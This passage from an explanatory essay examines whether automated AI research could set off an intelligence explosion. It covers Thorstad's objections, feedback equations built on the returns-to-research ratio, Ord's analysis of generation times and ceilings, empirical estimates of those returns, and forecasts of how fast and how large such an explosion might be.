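One of his reasons concerns the burden of proof. Sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so a few suggestive considerations can't establish that it would happen. He is asking for stronger evidence on all four conditions, not disputing any one of them. A defender can meet part of this burden by claiming less. The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe only has to compress several years of progress into a few months, which is far less than the gap between a person and a mouse. But a defender who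 makes only this weaker claim gives up the conclusion that AI++ would follow.

Thorstad disputes the third condition, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued between 1971 and 2014 only because increased research spending made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Putting AI in charge of research wouldn't solve this, he says, because the problems themselves are the source of the difficulty.

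The best answer to this objection is that research can keep getting harder without stopping progress, provided research effort grows as fast as the difficulty. That is why Moore's law lasted for decades. Human effort can't grow like that forever, but the effort of automated researchers grows each time AI improves. The outcome depends on whether this effort grows faster than the difficulty, which we can't infer for AI from the examples of medicine and farming.

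Bottlenecks threaten both the second and third conditions. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky's partial reply is that an AI short of one resource can look for methods that use less of it, whereas a heap of uranium can't adapt to a neutron-absorbing rod. This helps when there is a substitute for the scarce resource. Even so, progress at ten times the normal rate would count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition if it lasted for several months.

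Thorstad also cites physical limits, which count against the third condition too. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces more heat than a chip can get rid of. These limits apply to hardware, so they matter less for progress in software. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a ceiling, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop close to it. That seems right, given how slowly nerves carry signals. It shows that intelligence could exceed the human level, but not how quickly that could happen.

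Thorstad's last argument is against the proportionality thesis. He reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows this slowly relative to computing power, an intelligence explosion would need an even larger explosion in computing.

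This objection depends heavily on the choice of scale. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that rise exponentially. The same chess programs can therefore seem to improve slowly or explosively, depending on the measure. Chalmers concedes that his own argument can fail under a different measure of intelligence. Instead of measuring intelligence, a defender of the hypothesis does better to ask how much faster AI research goes when better AI does it, because time has an agreed unit. Thorstad's figures also concern added hardware and leave out most of what better algorithms contribute.

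His objections work well against anyone who thinks an explosion follows from the mere existence of AI+, but they don't show that the gains would fade before AI had far surpassed human intelligence.

### Do tools and institutions matter more than minds?

A different objection concerns the fourth condition. "Intelligence" can mean an individual's mental ability or the ability to achieve goals in general, including with the help of tools and other people. No individual, however clever, can build a skyscraper or send a spacecraft to the Moon alone. *Superintelligence 8* cites a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

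History supports this objection to some extent. People who lived 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, and in some groups perhaps 15 to 20% larger. Almost everything that separates their lives from ours came later, from writing, trade, laboratories and machines that help make better machines. On this view, technology has been improving itself for centuries as a whole system, and human thought is only one part of that system. If combustion engines and telephones had vanished in 1950, progress would have stopped until people rebuilt them, however intelligent those people were. A superintelligent machine would also depend on factories and supply chains.

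Supporters of this view add that computers have outperformed us at arithmetic and memory for decades, and that the world economy has grown more slowly during that time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because machines could do only some of the thinking, and the speed at which people did the rest limited overall progress. We can't infer from it what would happen if machines could do all the thinking.

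Culture also depends on minds that can use it. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra even after a million years with a device for passing on their skills. It seems more accurate to say that humans needed both brains and culture than to divide the credit between them. Groups don't always beat individuals, either. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against a team that anyone in the world could join by voting on the moves.

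The objection also depends on the machine starting without culture or collaborators. An AI trained on most of what people have written starts with much of our culture, and a company can run millions of copies that divide up the work, check one another's results and build new tools. The copies would form something like a scientific community, though they might organise it badly.

The objection therefore has less force against an explosion in AI research than against one in medicine or construction. An AI company has the computers, software and data in one place, while progress in those other fields depends on many other institutions.

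## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Bostrom's relation, effort divided by resistance, has no units, so nobody can check it against data. Economists who study innovation use a similar equation whose quantities they can estimate, and most recent work on the intelligence explosion starts from it. In its simplest version, a single ratio determines whether progress accelerates once machines do all the research.

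### The feedback equation

Software improves faster when more research goes into it, and more slowly once researchers have used up the easy ideas. In symbols:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is effective research labour, and dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed team would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement keeps shrinking.

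Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this equation to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995. In Jones's model, a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing at even a steady percentage rate. Jones suggested that technology has nevertheless grown exponentially because the population has grown too.

### What full automation changes

While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A, so the two form a feedback loop.

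Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could happen on a fixed stock of chips. In one, better software reduces the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Halving that compute lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E doubles when A doubles. In the other, better software makes training more efficient, so the developer gets a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

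In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and software grows faster the better it gets. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. If they are equal, growth is exponential. Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

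r = λ ÷ β

Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

The ratio r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort, if effort grows steadily for long enough. Under full automation, each doubling of A also doubles research effort. So if r is 1.4, one doubling of effort produces 1.4 doublings of A, which supply 1.4 doublings of effort for the next round. If r is 0.6, each round supplies fewer doublings of effort than the one before.

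The condition is harder to meet while people still do part of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the returns to research by how strongly better algorithms raise AI capability and by how strongly capability raises research effort. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. If a 10% improvement in algorithms raised research effort by only about 5%, for example, the returns to research would have to be above 2. Tadepalli instead splits the condition into two ratios, one for efficiency and one for capability. Both have to be above 1, and the lower one determines how fast progress can accelerate in the long run.

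### Ten times faster in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The ratio r is then about 1.39.

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Because growth is 1.31 times as fast, the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
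3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. The next takes 3.4 months, then 2.6, then 2.0.
4. For growth to become ten times as fast, A has to double about 8.5 times.
5. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If each doubling keeps taking 76% as long as the last, the doublings add up to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, when A becomes infinite. The same equation gives a plausible tenfold speed-up at 17 months and an impossible result two months later, so something it leaves out must limit A before then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

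The outcome is very different if r is below 1. In the table, only λ varies, while β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 3 years 3 months |
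| All nine together | 17 months | 3 years 5 months | 12 years 7 months |

Even in the last column, software ends up about 500 times better. Progress fades in that its percentage rate falls towards zero, but the software never stops improving.

Feedback that fades can also bring later milestones much closer, even if it has little effect on when human-level AI arrives. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) simulates a path on which, without feedback, AI becomes broadly competent after 24 years and superintelligent after 96. Adding feedback too weak to amplify itself brings the first date forward by less than three years and the second by about 22. Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration.

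The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly, so an estimate of r alone is not enough to predict when an explosion would happen. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. A tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months.

A λ of 1.40 is also unusual. Jones's model keeps λ at 1 or below, since researchers get in one another's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If this held, going from 10,000 researchers to two million, the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate of an automated workforce, would speed up progress more than 1,600-fold, and the first doubling would take about two hours. Chan and colleagues avoid this absurd result by starting from today's pace, without a sudden jump in labour. The example is best read as illustrating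 how quickly feedback could build up, not as predicting what would happen the day a company automated its research.

### When the exponent is close to one

Ord writes the same equation more compactly:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here p stands for 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, but in this section r means only λ ÷ β. In Chan and colleagues' example, p is 1.39, which matches r only because β is almost exactly 1. Either number can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, because p is above 1 exactly when r is.

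Roodman and others fitted this same hyperbolic equation to economic history, with p in place of 1 + B. An automated research company and a growing farming population could follow the same curve for different reasons.

The date at which the modeled quantity becomes infinite depends heavily on how far the exponent p is above 1. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows that if the quantity and its initial growth rate both start at 1, it becomes infinite after one unit of time with an exponent of 2, ten units with 1.1, and a hundred with 1.01. When the exponent is near 1, a small error in measuring it could move the predicted date by decades, or change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

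### Why the length of each round matters

Solomonoff's 1985 model reaches infinity in four years, which Ord explains with a simple sequence. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the research that keeps the speed doubling. As with Yudkowsky's imaginary chip designers, each doubling then takes half as long as the one before: two years, one year, six months and so on, which add up to four years.

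Solomonoff used a smooth equation, as did Moravec (1999) in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In Moravec's version, people working at a steady pace produce an ordinary exponential rise in computer speed, and the feedback begins only when computers do the work. With equally good improvements, computer speed would become infinite after 2.9 years if the AI researchers benefited from every small gain at once, compared with four years if they had to wait for each doubling.

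Ord's main contribution is to account for this delay. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back. People hardly notice such short steps, and a smooth equation describes them well. In AI research, a step can take months. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps build.

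Suppose Solomonoff's researchers need at least a month for each round. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken three weeks in the original model, but now it takes a month, and so does every later round. At the end of the fourth year, when speed would have become infinite in the original model, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then continues to double every month, which is extremely fast but only exponential growth.

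Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If a system's ability starts at 2 and each monthly round squares it, the next values are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, and the sequence eventually overtakes any exponential. After ten rounds, the number has more than 300 digits. But ability is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place and each one adds a finite amount.

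Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements for reaching infinity at a finite date. There are two:

- The generation times have to shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains from all those rounds have to add up to more than any fixed limit.

A singularity requires the rounds of self-improvement to fit into a finite time and their gains to add up to infinity, and doing extremely well on one requirement can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so the total gain never becomes infinite in a finite time, however large the gains become. If the rounds shorten only slightly faster, with round n taking 1/n^1.01 months, they all fit into about 101 months. The total gain would then become infinite even if the gains from each round shrank as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. So a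 singularity depends far more on shortening the rounds than on increasing what each one achieves.

Even smooth equations sometimes give growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. For example, each AI researcher's contribution might rise with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because a larger community exchanges slightly more useful ideas. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such cases are rare among smooth equations, but they are the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth when improvements come in steps.

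### How much difference would a minimum generation time make?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around a fixed model in seconds, but such quick loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Ord expects the gains from these quick loops to run out soon unless slower loops, such as training new models, also advance.

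This is a strong argument against a literal singularity but a much weaker one against an explosion. If the company in Chan and colleagues' example could put better AI researchers to work only once every three months, its research labour would stay the same between updates, and nine doublings would take about 27 months instead of 17. At 19 months, when the smooth equation gives infinity, software would be about 25 times as good as at the start. By the end of the third year, it would be more than 300,000 times as good. The wait therefore removes the singularity but delays the explosion by less than a year. The wait would matter more if the gains per round stopped growing.

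Ord expects progress to go through four phases. In phase 0, people do the research and progress is exponential, with a fairly constant doubling time. In phase 1, AI takes over more and more of the work and each round of improvement gets shorter, so progress is faster than exponential. In phase 2, the rounds can't get any shorter. If each one still multiplies AI's ability by the same factor, progress becomes exponential again, but faster than in phase 0. In phase 3, the possible improvements run out and AI's ability levels off.

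On this view, the debated acceleration is a transition from one exponential growth rate to a faster one. Its importance depends on how much the two rates differ, which the theorem doesn't determine. If the shortest possible round of self-improvement took a third as long as today's, progress would speed up about threefold. If it took a hundredth as long, a decade of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

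Burtsev finds a similar speed limit with a different model. He compares the extra research productivity that an improvement creates with the productivity lost because further progress is harder. He calls the result the reproduction number for AI research, by analogy with the number of new infections each infection causes. If the reproduction number is 2 and a better system takes six months to contribute to research, a small initial gain can at most double every six months. More money and compute bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise the limit.

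### Acceleration that comes from the measuring scale

The equation treats software quality as a number, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. The choice of method can make steady progress look like an explosion.

Suppose that an AI system makes ten mistakes in every hundred hours of work, and that each year its developers remove two of them:

| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours | Hours between mistakes |
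|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The middle and right-hand columns describe the same system, though the middle one falls in a straight line and the right-hand one accelerates to infinity in five years. The infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on this kind of work.

Ord applies this point to the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems. An upward bend in the curve of time horizons is therefore not enough to show that AI research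 is speeding itself up.

A change of scale can also hide acceleration. If one measure is the logarithm of another, as chess ratings are of the odds of winning, exponential growth in the second appears as linear growth in the first. Ord shows that some conclusions hold on both scales. For example, if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But whether growth is faster than exponential depends on which measure is used.

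Combined scores have similar problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the results of many tests on one scale. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a model's score depends on which tests and models are in the index, and perhaps on how much compute the model is allowed to use to answer. The slope of the trend over time is fairly robust to the choice of tests. But a sudden change in that slope could also come from a jump in companies' training compute, even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

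One way around the problem is to measure the feedback loop rather than the level of capability, by looking at how much more research a company gets done with its new system than with the old one, and how much better the next system is as a result. This works because stretching the capability scale changes two of the numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' condition in opposite directions, and their product stays the same. The loop is harder to observe than a test score, and few companies publish data that come close to measuring it.

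In the simplest models, A is how efficiently a company runs AI researchers of fixed ability, so even an accurate measure of A would leave out part of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Ord calls rapid growth in A a "labour explosion", because the researchers multiply without getting any smarter. He treats such models as something of a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues describe a less favourable possibility, in which algorithms improve at an accelerating rate while AI capability stays below a ceiling.

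### Why early results can't settle the question

Ord argues that watching a few rounds of self-improvement and checking whether each makes the next one faster cannot show conclusively whether an explosion will happen. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the rate of improvement changes with ability at every level, including levels that nobody has reached. Returns could strengthen or run out at those levels, whatever they are now.

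Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why a real acceleration might turn out to be a "growth spurt". The first is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the early gains may be substantial, but the rest of the work soon limits overall progress. The second is that some improvements have a low ceiling. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its efficiency.

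Burtsev finds that feedback just strong enough to amplify itself looks like ordinary progress at first, because the gains take time to build up. A large increase in spending, on the other hand, can produce rapid progress without any self-amplification. The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to whether AI is driving it.

Watching a single company can also mislead because, in Burtsev's model, three organisations can each be below the threshold while the three together are above it. An advance at one improves the tools of the others, and their advances later help the first. In his illustrative scenarios, the group that shares the most goes from broadly competent AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. A group of more secretive laboratories takes 6.1 years, even though one of them starts exactly at the threshold by itself.

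Larger gains also may not make the next round shorter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that checking each new system may take more resources as the systems improve. It concludes that gains over a few generations don't guarantee lasting acceleration.

Ord still counts strong returns as evidence for an explosion and weak returns as evidence against one. He suggests also tracking how the returns change and how quickly generation times fall, and proposes that governments consider requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. His objection defeats any claim to have detected a coming singularity. It is weaker against the forecast of a tenfold speed-up, which requires r to stay high for only about nine doublings. But nine doublings would make software about 500 times better than anything in the data, and a few early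 rounds can't show that the returns would last that long.

### Ceilings and S-curves

Any intelligence explosion must end. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Growth that accelerates and then levels off near a ceiling follows an S-shaped curve, and it is very hard to tell how high the ceiling is from the early part of the curve alone.

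Ord lists several possible ceilings, at very different heights. The highest is a limit on intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Energy is also limited, because the solar system has only one star. The best possible silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural networks may fall far short of what some other kind of program could achieve. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, especially what people know but never write down. Progress could also stop before reaching any of these ceilings if the system that begins the process has a weakness that its successors inherit.

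Some limits on self-improvement depend on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would stall until more chips arrived, however many good ideas the automated researchers had.

Adding a ceiling to the feedback equation shows why its height matters. In ordinary S-shaped growth, a braking term starts close to 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. With the same term, Chan and colleagues' example becomes

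growth rate of A = c × A^0.39 × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling, and A starts at 1. At first A/K is tiny, and the curve looks just like the one that leads to infinity. The growth rate peaks when A reaches 28% of the ceiling and then falls. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's software quality, progress never gets more than about 6.5 times as fast as at the start. A tenfold speed-up needs a ceiling of about 3,000, while a ceiling of a million would allow progress to become nearly 100 times as fast.

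These figures depend on the shape of the braking term, which was chosen only for convenience. The slowdown could start earlier and more gently, or later and more suddenly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the point at which such frictions would begin to slow automated AI research is unknown.

Estimates of the ceiling's height are also weak. The research group Forethought based its estimate partly on interviews about how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion on the post *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be*, one author calls the resulting limits "especially speculative" and accepts that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

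A ceiling may not be permanent. In Burtsev's model, it applies to a particular research approach, such as the current way of designing and training neural networks. As software approaches the ceiling, the reproduction number falls below 1 and self-amplification ends. A new kind of architecture could raise the ceiling and restart self-amplification. AI progress might then come as a series of S-curves, with a burst of acceleration after each breakthrough and a slower period while people or machines look for the next one.

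## Are the returns to AI research high enough?

Automated AI research speeds up only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. No company has fully automated its research, so economists estimate r from years when people did the research. They compare how many times the technology doubled with how many times research effort doubled.

### Harder ideas don't rule out acceleration

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made this comparison for a range of industries, products and firms, and found that ideas were getting harder to find in every case. Their best-known example is Moore's law, where research productivity fell eighteenfold.

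That fall implies a high r, although Thorstad treats it as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times. The 18-fold rise in effort that made up for the fall is about 4.2 doublings, so r was about 5. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, even though each doubling of density took more effort than the last.

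Chip progress didn't explode, because the chips did little of the research needed to design their successors. r also varies greatly between fields, so AI needs its own estimate. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about one third.

The chip figure also overstates r for an explosion driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software-only explosion, the number of researchers grows but the equipment doesn't.

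### Three estimates for AI

Most of the recent debate relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI. The estimates cover computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error).

They measured output using existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. These usually track the compute needed to match an older result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), for example, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), with Ho as lead author, provides the best-known estimate for language models. It compared 230 models and implied that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between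 2012 and 2023.

For input, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. A paper counted towards language models if the catalogue labelled it as both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors.)

The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

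One reason for the wide intervals is that Ho and Whitfill had only a single average growth rate for the output of each field. Computer chess has a much better record, because chess programs have had ratings for decades. A single growth rate can't separate the effect of adding researchers from that of ideas getting harder. This helps explain the improbably high λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' example. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than the two numbers behind it. That is reasonable, since r depends mainly on the two growth rates. But the intervals allow only for statistical error, not for the possibility that paper counts are a bad measure of research.

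Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew threefold a year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold, whereas measuring input by counting papers gave 1.9 for the same field.

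The result is just as sensitive to the output figure. Threefold growth a year means output doubles every seven and a half months. Chan and colleagues use a shorter doubling time of four and a half months, which gives an r of about 1.6 with the OpenAI data.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also reasoned from past returns to software research, and reached a more confident conclusion, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, published earlier in 2025. Ho and Whitfill agree that a software explosion is plausible at face value, but think the data and the model are too poor to rely on. Eth and Davidson later co-wrote, with Chan and colleagues, the paper that takes its values of r from Ho and Whitfill. The three works draw on a small pool of similar data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

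### Did software get the credit for hardware?

During the years these estimates cover, AI companies were both hiring researchers and buying chips. Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have happened only because there was more compute to run them on. In a software explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so any such progress would not occur.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most of the changes had each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains together, from the older design that transformers replaced up to a modern transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold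 improvement, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold. Even after adding improvements from other research, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000.

They found that most of the rest came from two changes that matter more as compute grows. One was the switch from LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, to transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the easier of two target scores, and 29 times as much to reach the harder one. Extending the trend to the largest models of 2017 gives transformers a 77-fold advantage.

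The other change was in how developers divide compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text. The usual advice in 2020 was to put most of any increase into size. In 2022 researchers found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, which saves more compute in larger training runs.

Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally). The switch to transformers alone accounts for nearly three-quarters, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put that switch's share at about a fifth.

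If developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then invented nothing while their compute grew fourfold a year, their software would still have seemed to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. It wouldn't have improved at all compared with the 2017 transformer. Anyone who estimated r from the first comparison would credit years of research with gains that came from buying chips.

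The bias could be large enough to change the answer. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings, and a 100-fold gain is about 6.6. If only the 100-fold gain counted, the estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall to just under 0.9. But that correction is probably too large. A company that automates its research will have a fixed but enormous stock of chips, so if its AI researchers found another design with the transformer's advantages, it could get the large-scale benefit at once.

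Finding such a design may itself take a lot of compute. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and test.

Gundlach and colleagues' figures are also uncertain. Their largest model had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so the large gains are extrapolations. Their figures also leave a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Part of that gap may not be real, because Whitfill has argued that the original estimate of 22,000 was about ten times too high. Reducing it to 2,200 would lower the 1.9 to about 1.5.

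### The cost of holding compute fixed

Compute is also an input to research. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 and $700 million on salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff but include staff equity and a broader range of research costs. They settle on a compute share of roughly two-thirds.

Suppose extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, but only imperfectly. Full automation then increases only labour, which is a third of the input, and Ho and Whitfill calculate that r has to be cut to about a third of its estimated value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. Only the very top of the interval for language models, which is 3.21 before the cut, would still be above 1.

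This is the most damaging correction, and Chan and colleagues leave it out of the example in which progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months. Its size depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute, which is unsettled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

### Reasons why r could be higher

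The estimates for language models cover only the first stage of training, so they leave out most of the gains from later training and from giving models better tools. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their ability from later training. If the same researchers also produced these gains, they achieved more than the estimates show, and r is higher than estimated.

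Paper counts also miss research from other fields. Transformers depend on residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, and this idea owes a lot to work in computer vision. The OpenAI figures leave out the university research that the company drew on. The effect of these omissions on the estimate of r depends on how fast the missing effort grew rather than how much of it there was. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, in which case including universities would lower the growth of the input and raise r. But they also think that outside ideas may be less useful to the leading companies, because nobody has tested them at a large enough scale.

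The estimates also treat better AI as equivalent to more researchers, which makes r too low if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. But software has plausibly improved much more slowly when measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, which would lower r.

The estimates may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They track the compute needed to train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Nobody knows whether the returns to research have been similar for both.

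Rough estimates exist for the corrections that lower r but not for most of those that raise it, so adding up only the estimated corrections would underestimate r. Still, the compute correction is so large that r stays above 1 only if the upward corrections are also large. A value near 1, on either side, fits the evidence better than a confident claim that r is 1.5 or 0.5.

### How fast and how large might an explosion be?

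Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought tried to forecast an explosion despite this uncertainty. Their model has three main inputs:

- **The returns to research.** They let r start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.
- **The initial jump.** When AI first takes over the research, software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8.
- **The room left for improvement.** Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

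They concluded that an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

This forecast depends heavily on the initial jump. With an eightfold jump and an r of exactly 1, progress doesn't accelerate any further, but each year still brings as much software progress as eight years did at the old rate. Even with r somewhat below 1, progress could be very fast for a short time before slowing down.

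How much software can still improve matters mainly for the most extreme outcomes. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up requires software to become about 500 times better, which is well within even the lowest limit that Davidson and Houlden allow. Compressing decades of progress into a year would take far more of the possible improvement.

In the discussion of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be*, one reader worried that the formal presentation would make the estimates look like real evidence for the forecast. This criticism is fair, because the highest r in the model is nine times the lowest, and the percentages depend on how likely the authors judged each value to be. The model is more useful for working out which of the three inputs matters most to a given outcome.

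### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments.

To measure how much software progress comes from better training data, a developer could train old and new algorithms on both old and new data, with the same compute each time. If data explained most of the progress, better algorithms alone would be less likely to cause an intelligence explosion. An explosion would still be possible, because AI systems can also improve data, for example by filtering out bad text or writing harder practice problems.

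Another experiment would randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and count the useful improvements each finds. Random assignment matters because companies tend to give the most compute to their best people, which makes it hard to tell whether the compute or the talent produced the result. If researchers with a tenth of the usual budget did nearly as well as the rest, cutting r to a third would be much too severe.

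Researchers could also check whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have started to do this, and most of the changes they tested seemed to give roughly the same advantage at every size. The transformer was the exception. Its benefit in the smallest models was about a tenth of its estimated benefit at the largest scale of 2017. If the most valuable ideas usually help more at larger scales, automated researchers will need large experiments to recognise them.

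A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that this was the right approach. They thought that existing research probably contains the relevant data, and that it would be better to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for so many examples and its inability to keep learning on the job. Those obstacles affect when a company could automate its research, but even understanding them fully would not show whether progress would accelerate afterwards, which r determines.

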